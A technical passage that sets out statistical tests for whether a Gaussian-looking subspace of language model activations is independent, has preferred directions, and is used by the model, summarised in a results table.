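If a search finds a subspace in which activations look Gaussian, the following tests check whether the conditional result applies to it. They should use documents that were not used in the search, because a search can find misleading projections by chance. They should also use activations at their original lengths. If all activations are scaled to the same length, the rest of the activation must be smaller when the Gaussian part is larger, so the two cannot be independent.

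Joint normality can be tested by whitening the g coordinates of the subspace and comparing them with artificial Gaussian data of the same size. Comparing squared lengths, which have mean g and variance 2g for Gaussian data, checks for changes in overall scale. Running the same search for non-Gaussian directions on both datasets checks for differences between directions. With a million independent tokens, an excess kurtosis of 0.01 in a known direction is about two standard errors from zero. Neighbouring tokens are related, so the real precision is lower.

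A jointly Gaussian subspace can still depend on other coordinates, as Z did in the parabola example. One way to test this is to combine the subspace coordinates of one token with the remaining coordinates of another, and train a classifier to tell these shuffled activations from real ones. If the two parts are independent, no classifier can beat 50% on new documents. If they are dependent, the other coordinates may help determine the axes. For a function q of the other coordinates, independence makes the matrix E[q·zzᵀ] a multiple of the identity, where z holds the whitened subspace coordinates. If the matrix has unequal eigenvalues, its eigenvectors pick out directions in the subspace. In the parabola example, using the second coordinate as q separates Z from W.

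**Seeds and samples.** One check is to train dictionaries inside the subspace with different seeds and on separate sets of documents, then compare their agreement with that of dictionaries trained on artificial Gaussian data. A fixed threshold such as a cosine of 0.7 can mislead in few dimensions. In a plane, four columns at right angles always include one within 45 degrees of any direction, so every latent would have a match. It also helps to rotate the whitened coordinates at random before each run and undo the rotation afterwards, because only directions that come from the data, rather than from the method's preference for certain coordinates, will follow the rotation.

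With the tokens kept in order, we can compute lagged covariance matrices of the whitened coordinates. If the sources are uncorrelated with each other at every lag, these matrices are symmetric and share the same eigenvectors. Any symmetric matrix has eigenvectors, so we can't tell from a single lag whether they are shared. The same eigenvectors should appear at several lags and in separate sets of documents.

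One can test whether the model uses the subspace by replacing each activation's coordinates in it with those from an unrelated text and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. The four tests above do not establish this. If the subspace coordinates are independent of the rest of the activation, the swap leaves the distribution of single activations unchanged, so any damage comes from losing the information and not from creating unusual activations.

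| Test | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Joint normality | Some directions are less Gaussian than others | ICA or a dictionary may recover directions |
| Joint normality | Only the overall length is non-Gaussian | The subspace is not Gaussian, but its distribution still favours no axes |
| Joint normality | Indistinguishable from Gaussian data | The subspace is Gaussian as far as this sample can tell |
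| Dependence | The classifier beats chance | Some of the subspace belongs to the non-Gaussian part, and the other coordinates may fix axes |
| Dependence | The classifier does not beat chance | If normality also holds, the conditional result applies as far as the tests can tell, and only the subspace is meaningful |
| Seeds and samples | More agreement than on Gaussian data, even after random rotations | The activations favour some directions, so an earlier test missed something |
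| Seeds and samples | No more agreement than on Gaussian data | This method found no reliable directions, but another might |
| Lagged covariance | Unequal eigenvalues, with the same eigenvectors across lags and documents | Token order separates the directions, even if they are Gaussian |
| Lagged covariance | Equal eigenvalues at every lag | Directions must come from changes in variance, labels, weights or interventions |
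| Use by the model | Predictions get worse | The subspace carries information that the model uses |
| Use by the model | Predictions stay the same | The subspace behaves like noise on the texts tested |
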